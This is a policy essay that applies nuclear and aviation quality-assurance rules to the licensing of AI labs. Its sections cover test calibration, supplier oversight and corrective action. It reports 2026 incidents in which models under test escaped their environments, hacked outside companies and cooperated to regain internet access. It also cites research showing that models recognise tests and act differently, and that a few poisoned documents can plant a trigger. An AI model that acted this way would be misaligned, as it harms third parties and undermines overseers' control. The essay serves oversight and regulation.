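A weld can look sound and still be brittle inside. X-rays show many cracks and gaps, but they don't measure strength, and a test that measures strength directly may destroy the weld. The law therefore controls how people make the weld, by requiring qualified welders and procedures. A company typically qualifies a procedure by making a sample weld, cutting it up, and bending and pulling the pieces. It can then use the procedure within set limits on factors such as the type and thickness of the metal. If it makes a change that could affect strength, it has to test a new sample.

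In February 2021 a subcontractor welded three sets of fire extinguisher brackets to the containment vessel of Vogtle Unit 3, the steel shell that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. The subcontractor was not qualified for the job and had no qualified procedure, and the drawing did not allow welding there. Southern Nuclear found the fault itself and showed that the vessel could still perform its function, but the NRC treated the welding as a violation because the vessel's quality was unacceptable or unknown until the company dealt with the welds.

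Training a model fits ASME's definition well. The result depends on the data, the rewards and the engineers' choices, and no set of tests covers everything the finished model might do. Later tests can also miss the effects of conditions during training. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, a log of the agents' unauthorized internet access would have been a warning to anyone deciding whether to use the research model that trained during those weeks.

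The comparison fails when the lab tries to qualify its training procedure. ASME considers a procedure qualified when someone has shown that it meets the specified requirements for its purpose. Engineers know a weld's requirements before they start, including its strength and the largest flaw they will accept. Nobody has a list like this for a model's full behavior, because users can ask it to do almost anything. A lab can write partial requirements, such as that the model must refuse to help make biological weapons, but a training procedure could meet all of them and still produce a model that does something harmful nobody had thought to prohibit.

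Samples are also less informative for models than for welds. A sample weld is a good guide to other welds in the same metal and thickness, but a small model may not show how a much larger one will behave. Labs also change their methods with nearly every model, so any qualification would soon lapse. Unlike a welder, though, a lab can make an exact copy of checkpoint 40 and attack it as hard as it likes without damaging the original.

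A regulator could still control the process without calling it qualified. Under Criterion X, a licensee that can't inspect a product must monitor the methods, equipment and people instead. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, the licensee must do both. For checkpoint 40, this would mean logging the data sources, reward rules, the model's network access and any alarms, and checking the training tasks for any that reward cheating. The regulator could also list the changes, such as a new kind of reward, after which the lab must repeat its safety tests. These controls would give much less confidence than a qualified welding procedure does, but they would catch known mistakes.

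### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Criterion XI requires written test procedures with acceptance limits, adequate instruments, suitable conditions, and an evaluation of the results. For example, a nuclear plant tests its emergency diesel generators by simulating a loss of outside power and timing how quickly they start and begin powering the safety pumps. ASME requires the test record to show the item tested, the date, the tester, the observations, the result, any action taken on deviations, and who evaluated the result.

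Test conditions matter for AI as well. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a few faults in the software that ran its coding tests, which the center's staff found during their first large runs and then fixed. It also documents the hardware, because hardware may affect scores. Checkpoint 40's hacking score could fall just because a server crashed and the test software counted the lost attempts as failures.

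Criterion XII requires the licensee to calibrate its instruments at set intervals. If a routine check finds that a torque wrench used to tighten bolts on a safety pump reads high, ASME requires the company to take the wrench out of use until someone recalibrates it. The company must also assess whether earlier results are still valid, so it would have to identify the bolts tightened since the last good check.

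OpenAI's audits of two coding tests show how far an AI test can be out of calibration. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from open-source software. A model solves a problem if its fix passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later review, in which at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed.

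The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). About a third of the 138 had tests that rejected correct fixes for not matching particular details. One test looked for a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI audited problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit. A model that could solve none of the 82 would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, close to that limit, so the test could hardly distinguish between the top models any more.

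The audit also found a fault that raises scores. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI used another model to give the models hints that would help them recall the tasks, so the experiment shows that they had seen some answers but not how much this helped them.

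OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that screening software flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks. One review, by AI agents and a researcher who made the final judgments, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Another, by groups of five software engineers per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the screening, so the true share may be higher.

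The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of those tasks probably had tests that accepted an incomplete fix, and on others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer.

These audits examined tests of coding skill, but tests of dangerous capabilities could have the same faults, and a wrongly low score would make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 60 of the lab's 200 hacking tasks reject correct solutions, and checkpoint 40 can solve 65% of the other 140. It passes 91 tasks and scores 45.5%. The lab concludes that the model doesn't need tighter security, although it scores well over the limit on the sound tasks.

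OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, much as a manufacturer would stop using a faulty wrench. ASME's rule would also have required OpenAI to review past decisions that relied on those scores. There may be some such decisions, since the company has said that tracking progress in coding is an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

### Calibrating a test without a standard

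A nuclear plant calibrates its wrenches against equipment with a known relationship to national standards. Where no national standard exists, ASME lets the company calibrate on some other basis if it documents that basis. An AI lab would have to document its own basis for most of its safety tests, because there is no national standard for abilities such as hacking.

A lab could have an expert solve each task to confirm that it is possible, and check that the grading software accepts the correct solution and rejects a deliberately wrong one. It could also run an older model alongside each new one and investigate if the older model's score changed. The Center for AI Safety checked its setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Matching scores show that two testers get the same result from the same tasks, but not that the tasks are good.

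In aviation, DO-330, a companion standard to DO-178C, covers the software tools that engineers use in certification. According to Zietsman, a company must requalify a tool that has changed. If only the tool's operating environment has changed, the company must either show that the new environment is equivalent or requalify the tool. A more capable model is a major change in a test's environment, so the lab should have to show that last year's hacking tasks still work as a test of checkpoint 40.

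Calibrating a test does not help if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Labs have since replaced both models, and newer ones may well be better at recognizing tests. Appendix B does not address this problem because it was written for physical parts, which cannot recognize a test.

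### The record of checkpoint 40

Criterion XVII requires enough records to prove that people did the work properly, and those records must be easy to find. ASME does not accept a document as a valid record until an authorized person has signed, stamped or otherwise authenticated it. If an engineer finds a crack in a pipe 30 years after construction, the records should identify the metal the welder used and whether the original X-ray showed a flaw.

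| Criterion | Record for checkpoint 40 | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| III, design control | Comparison of the hacking test with the framework, by someone who did not write the test | Ask an outside expert which attacks the tasks omit |
| V, procedures | Dated test instructions, including the pass mark | Compare the date with that of the first result |
| VI, document control | Every change to the tasks and grading rules, with the approver's name | Look for changes after the scores arrived |
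| VIII, identification | Fingerprint of the checkpoint and of its parent | Recompute the fingerprint from the file in use |
| IX, special processes | Log of data, rewards, network access and alarms in training | Examine a random sample of training tasks |
| X, inspection | The attempts that an inspector reread, and any disagreements with the grades | Reread a different sample |
| XI, test control | Results of every attempt, including crashes | Rerun some of the tasks |
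| XII, measuring equipment | Known faults in the test and the older model's scores | Submit a wrong solution and see if it fails |
| XIV, status | Current label and permitted uses | Try to load an untested checkpoint |
| XVII, records | Index showing where each record is and how long to keep it | Ask for one without notice |

The lab's own software could produce most of this automatically, and an outsider with enough access could check it without understanding how the model works. Rows IX and XII are the hardest, because the record can be complete and accurate without showing that the model is safe or that the hacking tasks measure the right thing.

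A full record of a successful hacking attempt would be useful to a criminal, so outside inspectors might have to read the most sensitive records on the lab's premises.

### AI quality rules in Europe and at ISO

Article 17 of the EU AI Act resembles Appendix B. It requires a written quality management system that covers, among other things, design control and verification, testing before, during and after development, data management, record-keeping and managers' responsibilities. It applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

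European standards bodies published EN 18286, a standard for Article 17, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists October 14, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission's recognition applied. A company that follows a recognized standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

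Article 17 would not apply to checkpoint 40. The Act covers high-risk systems once a company sells them or puts them into service, and it generally exempts research and testing before that point. EN 18286 is primarily for the same companies, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice covers those duties.

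ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has a wider reach. Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it and pay a private certifier to audit its compliance. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard requires a company to assess AI risks, control its documents and carry out impartial internal audits, but the company decides which of the listed controls apply to it and must justify its choices.

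Both sets of rules are weaker than Appendix B on the points that matter most for checkpoint 40. Neither requires someone other than the designer to verify each safety-related design, or makes quality staff independent of cost and schedule. Neither has an equivalent of Criterion IX or a specific duty to review past decisions after a test turns out to be faulty. Violating Article 17 can lead to fines, however, whereas a company that fails an ISO audit loses only its certificate.

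The nuclear industry has had a similar choice between general and specific standards. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* records that NRC staff compared Appendix B with ISO 9001, a general quality standard used in many industries. But as of May 2025, according to an industry paper, the only standards the NRC had endorsed for meeting Appendix B were NQA-1 and its predecessors. An AI regulator that accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as sufficient would require less than the NRC does.

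### Would document control stall research?

Researchers could object that these rules suit a design that stays the same for decades, such as a reactor's, where the owner can wait for a signature before moving a valve. An AI researcher may change a reward rule ten times in a day and discard nine versions, and usually doesn't know in advance which experiment will matter. If each change needed a second person's approval, researchers would run fewer experiments or stop recording their changes.

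Appendix B covers only safety-related work, and the licensee must list the equipment it applies to. NQA-1 has lighter requirements for exploratory tests than for acceptance tests. Engineers who run a test only to get design data must plan, document and evaluate it, but they do not have to show that an item meets its requirements.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that documentation rules have enabled innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable, but it offers no data. Even if the claim is true, it would not settle the matter for AI, because aircraft software changes much less often than AI models.

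The reply about safety-related work is stronger, but it depends on a lab being able to tell which work is safety-related. A nuclear plant's engineers know which pumps and valves would prevent a meltdown. At an AI lab, an experiment that looks like pure research can create a hazard, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A rule exempting anything called research would have exempted that test.

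A better boundary would be based on what a model can access and which decisions depend on the work. A small experiment on an isolated computer would need only automatic logging. The full controls would apply to checkpoint 40 because engineers want to use it on real code, to the hacking test because it determines the level of security, and to the software that contains the model. They would also apply to any experiment that gives a capable model network access. Researchers would still lose some time at those points, and a lab under pressure would be tempted to describe its experiments as smaller or more isolated than they are. The regulator would therefore need to approve the boundary and check a sample of the work the lab had left outside it.

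## Responsibility for contractors and suppliers

AI labs buy training data, rent computers and hire outside firms to test their models, much as airlines send aircraft to repair firms and nuclear utilities buy pumps. Under both aviation and nuclear law, a company can contract out work but remains responsible for it.

### Airline maintenance

An airline is primarily responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy. It may hire another company to do the maintenance, but it keeps that responsibility (eCFR, *Responsibility for airworthiness*, section 121.363). The contractor must follow the airline's own manual, according to the FAA's *Maintenance, preventive maintenance, and alterations programs* (2022).

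The eCFR's *Contract maintenance* also requires contractors to work under the airline's supervision and control when they do scheduled maintenance or any work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. The airline must give the FAA a list of its contractors and update it every month.

The FAA's *Continuing analysis and surveillance* (§ 121.373, 2022) requires an airline to keep checking whether its maintenance and inspection programs work and to correct any deficiencies, even if another company carries out those programs. A research report for the FAA traces this duty to 1964.

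If a contractor overhauled an airline's landing gear, the airline would audit the workshop to see whether mechanics follow the manual, and track the faults that pilots report afterwards. If gear from that workshop failed twice as often as other gear, the airline would have to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. The airline needs both audits and fault reports, because an audit can miss a bad procedure that everyone follows, and fault reports come too late if the first mistake destroys an aircraft.

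### ValuJet 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, grew from two aircraft in 1993 to about 50 in early 1996 and contracted out its heavy maintenance. That spring, mechanics at SabreTech, a contractor in Miami, removed old oxygen generators while preparing three used aircraft that ValuJet had bought. These canisters produce oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that makes the canisters very hot.

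ValuJet's instructions required a safety cap on every generator that could still fire. SabreTech had no caps, but its mechanics signed the paperwork as if they had fitted them. Its staff then boxed the generators and described them on the shipping ticket as empty canisters. On May 11 ValuJet's ground staff loaded the boxes onto Flight 592, although the airline had no permission to carry hazardous materials. A fire started in the cargo hold, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

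In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed SabreTech for failing to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contract maintenance, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. It listed the FAA's poor monitoring of ValuJet's heavy maintenance, including the airline's oversight of contractors, as a contributing factor. In February 1996, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet, but it let the airline keep flying.

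AviationPros' *CASS ... Too Little ... Too Late* argues that continuing analysis and surveillance should have covered the removal and shipping of the generators, and that this might have prevented the accident. Fault reports would probably not have helped, since nothing had yet gone wrong with the boxes of generators. But someone from ValuJet who compared the signed paperwork with them would have seen that the caps were missing.

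The FAA spent the next month inspecting ValuJet intensively. Under an agreement with the agency, the airline stopped flying on June 17, and it later had to show that it was fit to hold its certificate. The FAA returned the certificate in late August, and after a separate fitness review by the Department of Transportation, ValuJet resumed flights on September 30 between Atlanta and four other cities. The FAA also began requiring airlines to list in their operations specifications the contractors that do substantial maintenance.

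### Nuclear suppliers

Under Criterion IV of Appendix B, a nuclear licensee's order for a safety pump must state requirements such as the pressure the pump has to withstand, and may require the manufacturer to run its own QA program. Under Criterion VII, the licensee must evaluate suppliers before choosing them and use inspections or documentary evidence to check what they deliver.

The licensee must also reassess its suppliers' quality control periodically. Utilities typically audit suppliers of safety-related items every three years. Because many utilities buy from the same companies, they formed a joint group called NUPIC in 1989 to share audits. This saves money, but a fault the auditors miss goes undetected by every utility that relied on the audit.

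Some manufacturers won't run a nuclear QA program because they sell too little to nuclear plants. A utility can still use an ordinary factory relay in a safety system through a process called commercial-grade dedication. Engineers identify the characteristics that the safety function depends on, such as the relay's switching voltage and its ability to work during an earthquake. They then verify those characteristics through tests, inspections, a survey of the manufacturer, or a review of the relay's past performance. The utility or specialist firm that dedicates the relay also becomes responsible for reporting defects in it.

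That duty comes from 10 CFR Part 21, a 1977 NRC rule that applies directly to suppliers. A supplier of safety-related parts must evaluate any departure from the technical requirements in the purchasing documents, normally within 60 days of discovering it. If the departure could create a substantial safety hazard, the supplier must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person then has two days to make sure the NRC knows.

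A supplier that can't evaluate a fault because it doesn't know how a plant uses its part must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. Part 21 also covers safety-related services such as design, inspection and testing. The NRC can fine directors and officers who knowingly fail to report.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Irregular, a firm based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks on which labs test their models' hacking ability. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported three incidents in which models under test reached real organizations. All three involved an environment that Irregular provided. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also operated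 the environments in Meta's case and in a separate OpenAI case disclosed on August 4.

Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the test machines did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed the fault until Anthropic's review in July, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic said that both companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the logs during them, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards.

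Checking the machines beforehand would have been by far the most reliable of these. Only six of 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, so someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶). An engineer who tried to open an outside website from an affected machine would have found the fault at once.

Irregular admits a second mistake in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had given a fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain, and they did not catch this in their usual background check. Irregular says its customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check a complicated setup.

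Anthropic's own review was also incomplete. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while assembling records for METR and the company disclosed in September. The company also revised its July diagnosis, which had blamed operational mistakes more than the models. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and added recklessness to its explanation. Anthropic was responsible for how the models behaved after a contractor's mistake gave them internet access.

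### What the companies said about responsibility

Anthropic came closest to accepting the airline rule. It said in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised to check its suppliers more rigorously. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the cause to a third party's test environment. These statements can both be true, since an airline may name the repair firm that made a mistake and still be responsible for the mistake.

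Meta disclosed its case on August 5. Its spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular," Meta's contractor, and promised a full retrospective (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular told Reuters that Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

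Google's tests took place in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected labs about the fault in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the incidents warranted disclosure because the three companies suffered no harm. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests. Google says it also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies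 during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Irregular blamed human error for the matching name. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, and that the firm had fixed the problem the same day. None of these accounts identifies which company was supposed to set the controls. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. Criterion IV would have required much of that in writing before the tests began.

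In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account. The firm did not say how many incidents there were, when they happened or who was responsible for each fix. A licensed lab would have to obtain those details from its supplier and show them to a regulator.

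### Which suppliers a lab license should reach

A license should cover any supplier whose mistakes could expose a model's weights, mislead the lab about what the model can do, or let the model cause harm. These suppliers include testing firms, data vendors and cloud providers, though each would need different checks.

| Supplier | Possible fault | Check by the lab before use | Supplier's duty to report defects |
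|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | Open network, real targets, wrong grades | Try to reach the internet; verify target names; submit a wrong answer | Full duty, to the regulator and every affected customer |
| Data vendor | Corrupted data, flawed training tasks, leaked secrets | Trace the data's origin; sample it; review who has access | Known tampering, breaches and faulty batches |
| Cloud provider | Weak separation between customers, missing logs, exposed weights | Attack the separation; rehearse a shutdown; compare logs | Full duty only for services built for frontier labs |

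Part 21's duty to report would suit testing firms well, because one firm may use the same setup for several competing labs. Irregular warned its customers voluntarily, but a legal duty would also have brought in a regulator while Google still considered the matter private. Testing firms depend on the labs for their income, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between them as lopsided. A duty to report would let a firm tell a regulator about a fault without asking its client's permission.

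Part 21 mainly covers departures from what the buyer specified. If a contract didn't mention internet access, the supplier could argue that an open connection was not a defect. A version for AI would need minimum requirements that apply even when the contract omits them, such as a closed network unless both companies approve an exception in writing.

The 60-day limit is also too long. A firm that completed a round of tests every 48 to 72 hours could finish another 20 to 30 rounds before the deadline. A better rule would make the firm stop using a faulty setup immediately and warn customers within a day or two, without waiting to find out whether anyone was harmed.

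To warn the right customers, a testing firm must know which tests used a faulty setup. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that testing firms keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment and its network settings. Customers could then ask whether a fault found during someone else's test had affected their own. Private contracts could include these terms now, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them.

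The problem extends beyond Irregular. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents probed Epoch's site in October during an alignment test involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs. That month, US agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents, including reporting them, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary.

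Data vendors are harder to cover. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. If a vendor delivered 10 million documents including 250 of these, a lab that read 10,000 at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing any of them. Inspection on delivery would therefore usually miss them, so the lab would have to control where the data came from and who could change it. A reporting duty would help only if the vendor discovered the tampering.

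Security failures at a supplier's own suppliers can also expose a lab. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes how a chain of breaches at third-party tools helped unauthorized people reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. One of the tools, LiteLLM, was allegedly breached because of fake security credentials from one of its own suppliers. A lab should therefore require its suppliers to pass the same conditions on to any subcontractor that can reach a model or its training data, and should not treat a supplier's security certificate as proof of security.

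Cloud providers resemble the relay manufacturer. They sell the same service to many customers and are unlikely to redesign all of it for a few labs. A lab could use a form of dedication, identifying the features that its safety depends on and testing those. This would work poorly if the provider didn't allow those tests or withheld the relevant logs. A provider that builds a data center specifically for frontier training is more like a nuclear supplier, so the full reporting duty would be reasonable for it.

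Suppliers may object that such duties will drive them out of the market. The nuclear industry's experience gives this objection some support. Many manufacturers dropped their nuclear QA programs as orders for new plants dried up, leaving utilities to rely more on dedication. Few firms can run advanced hacking tests, and losing even one or two would leave labs to do more of their own testing. It would make sense to begin with the duty to report, which costs little until something goes wrong, and phase in full QA programs later.

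Congress would also have to extend the regulator's authority to suppliers, because a license binds only the company that holds it. Part 21 is based on a 1974 statute that covers companies supplying components to nuclear facilities. A US regulator might still struggle to make a foreign firm like Irregular report defects. The lab's license could partly address this by listing approved testing firms in its operations specifications and barring the lab from using a firm that refused to report them.

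## Finding, reporting and correcting faults

A supplier's warning helps only if the company receiving it acts, and many faults start inside the company. Airlines and nuclear licensees must therefore search for their own faults, correct them and check that the corrections worked. OpenAI paused and restarted its most advanced training twice in the second half of 2026, so its record is a good test of whether a lab could meet the same duties.

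### Safety assurance

Federal regulations (14 CFR § 5.71) require an airline to audit its processes, watch for changes in its operating environment, and investigate incidents, possible violations and warnings from outsiders. Section 5.73 requires it to compare the results with its own safety objectives, in reviews that include the accountable executive. Section 5.75 requires it to correct the deficiencies it finds.

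Suppose an airline wants fewer than 2 in 100 landings to follow an unstable approach, one where the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before touchdown. Flight recorders show that it meets this target overall, but the rate at one airport is 6 in 100. Crews explain that controllers there keep them high for too long. The airline asks the controllers for an earlier descent, trains crews to fly the steeper descent in the meantime, and checks the next few months of data to see whether the rate falls.

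A lab could do the same with its agents' attempts to reach blocked systems. It could set a limit on attempts per 10,000 tasks and chart the rate during each training run. OpenAI found only afterwards that such attempts had become more common during one of its runs, and a chart might have revealed this earlier. The data come from logs that a lab already keeps, and an outsider with access to them could recalculate the rate. The chart would miss any kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought to count.

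### Reports that employees can make without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

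The FAA responded by funding a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

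Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each employee's report and decides how to fix the problem. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not penalize the employee, and the airline normally agrees not to either. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety.

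These programs let some careless people escape punishment, but through them the FAA and the airlines learn of mistakes that no recorder or inspector would have caught. Part 5 now requires every airline to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards and suggest solutions without fear of reprisal. A manufacturer that holds both the type certificate and the production certificate for an aircraft must also send the FAA a summary of its employees' reports every six months.

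Labs need protected reporting as much as airlines do. An engineer who realizes that he left a test machine connected to the internet has little reason to say so if he expects to lose his job. People responding to a breach could also search a shared file of such reports. At OpenAI in July, such a search might have turned up the message board that another team had seen in May.

A lab could set up a fault-reporting system for its employees in a few weeks. A regulator could read a sample of the reports and compare the totals from year to year. If a lab with thousands of employees receives no reports, its staff are probably afraid to make them.

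### Faulty items and internal audits

Criterion XV of *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* covers items that do not meet their requirements. If a valve arrives with walls thinner than the drawing allows, staff tag it, record the fault, store it separately and tell whoever planned to install it. Engineers then follow written procedures to reject, repair or rework the valve, or to accept it as it is if they can justify using it.

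A lab can isolate a faulty model by removing access to its file. Telling everyone affected is harder, because labs often train one model on the output of another, which is called distillation, and the second model may pick up the first one's faults. OpenAI said in its August technical report that it would test models for misaligned behavior even if it used them only internally or as teachers for distillation. Under Criterion XV, it would also need to list every model trained on a faulty model's output and decide what to do about each.

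The criterion works only if there is a requirement that the item can fail to meet. The agents that gained unauthorized internet access at OpenAI broke the rules for their environment, but it is unclear what requirement the research model trained during those weeks failed to meet. A lab could address this by treating any model trained during a security breach as faulty until someone independent has reviewed it.

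Criterion XVIII requires a licensee to audit its whole QA program at planned intervals, using trained people who are not directly responsible for the area being audited. Managers of that area must review the results, and auditors must recheck weak areas where necessary. At a lab, an auditor might take 50 alarms that on-call staff had dismissed and ask another team to judge them again. Audits are better at finding bad habits than at stopping emergencies. Even a monthly audit could easily have come too late for OpenAI's alarm of June 27, because the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

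### Why serious faults need a cause

Criterion XVI requires the licensee to correct every fault promptly. For "significant conditions adverse to quality", the licensee must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and document the condition, its cause and the action taken and report them to the appropriate managers.

Nuclear plants distinguish serious faults from minor ones because investigation takes time. Staff at a large plant may record several thousand faults a year, and investigating every failed light bulb would leave too few people to investigate the serious faults. But replacing a part can leave the cause of a serious fault in place. If a pump's bearing failed because the oil supply was blocked, a new bearing will fail too.

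A company has to look for the cause of a fault only if it rates the fault as significant, so the requirement depends on the company's own judgment.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

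The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a corrective action program, and its staff used it. They reported boric acid on the lid during the refueling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and cleaned off some of it each time, but did not establish where it came from. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building, and staff had to change the filters every few days instead of the usual once a month. They also kept washing boric acid off the air coolers. They dealt with each problem without connecting it to the others.

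FirstEnergy's own investigation found that the company had put production ahead of safety, and that staff had rated problems as less serious than they were and treated symptoms instead of causes. The NRC was also at fault. It had asked plants at high risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced that decision. The plant stayed shut for two years, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time.

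An inspector at Davis-Besse would have learned more by taking a closed report, such as the one on the acid in 1998, and looking for the same symptom in later reports. Checking only that each report had a signature and a closing date would have turned up little wrong.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first restart, on July 7, resembles what happened at Davis-Besse. Responders had repaired one weakness without working out how the agents were cooperating, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

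OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20. According to its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The post also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

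OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag dangerous behavior. If the flag concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, which it wasn't on June 27, but agents could still keep acting for about an hour after the flag. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

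The technical report followed on August 26. It explained the causes and included a plan to improve security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, which was close to the written record that Criterion XVI requires. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

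On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on October 1.

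The September incident seems to be a repeat under Criterion XVI, because in both July and September a model that OpenAI had tried to isolate got onto the internet, and the main purpose of the August repairs was to prevent that. The company could argue that it was not a repeat because the July agents exploited unknown software flaws and the September model exploited a configuration error, but that reading seems too narrow. Some of the weaknesses that the red team found in September probably already existed when the largest run restarted.

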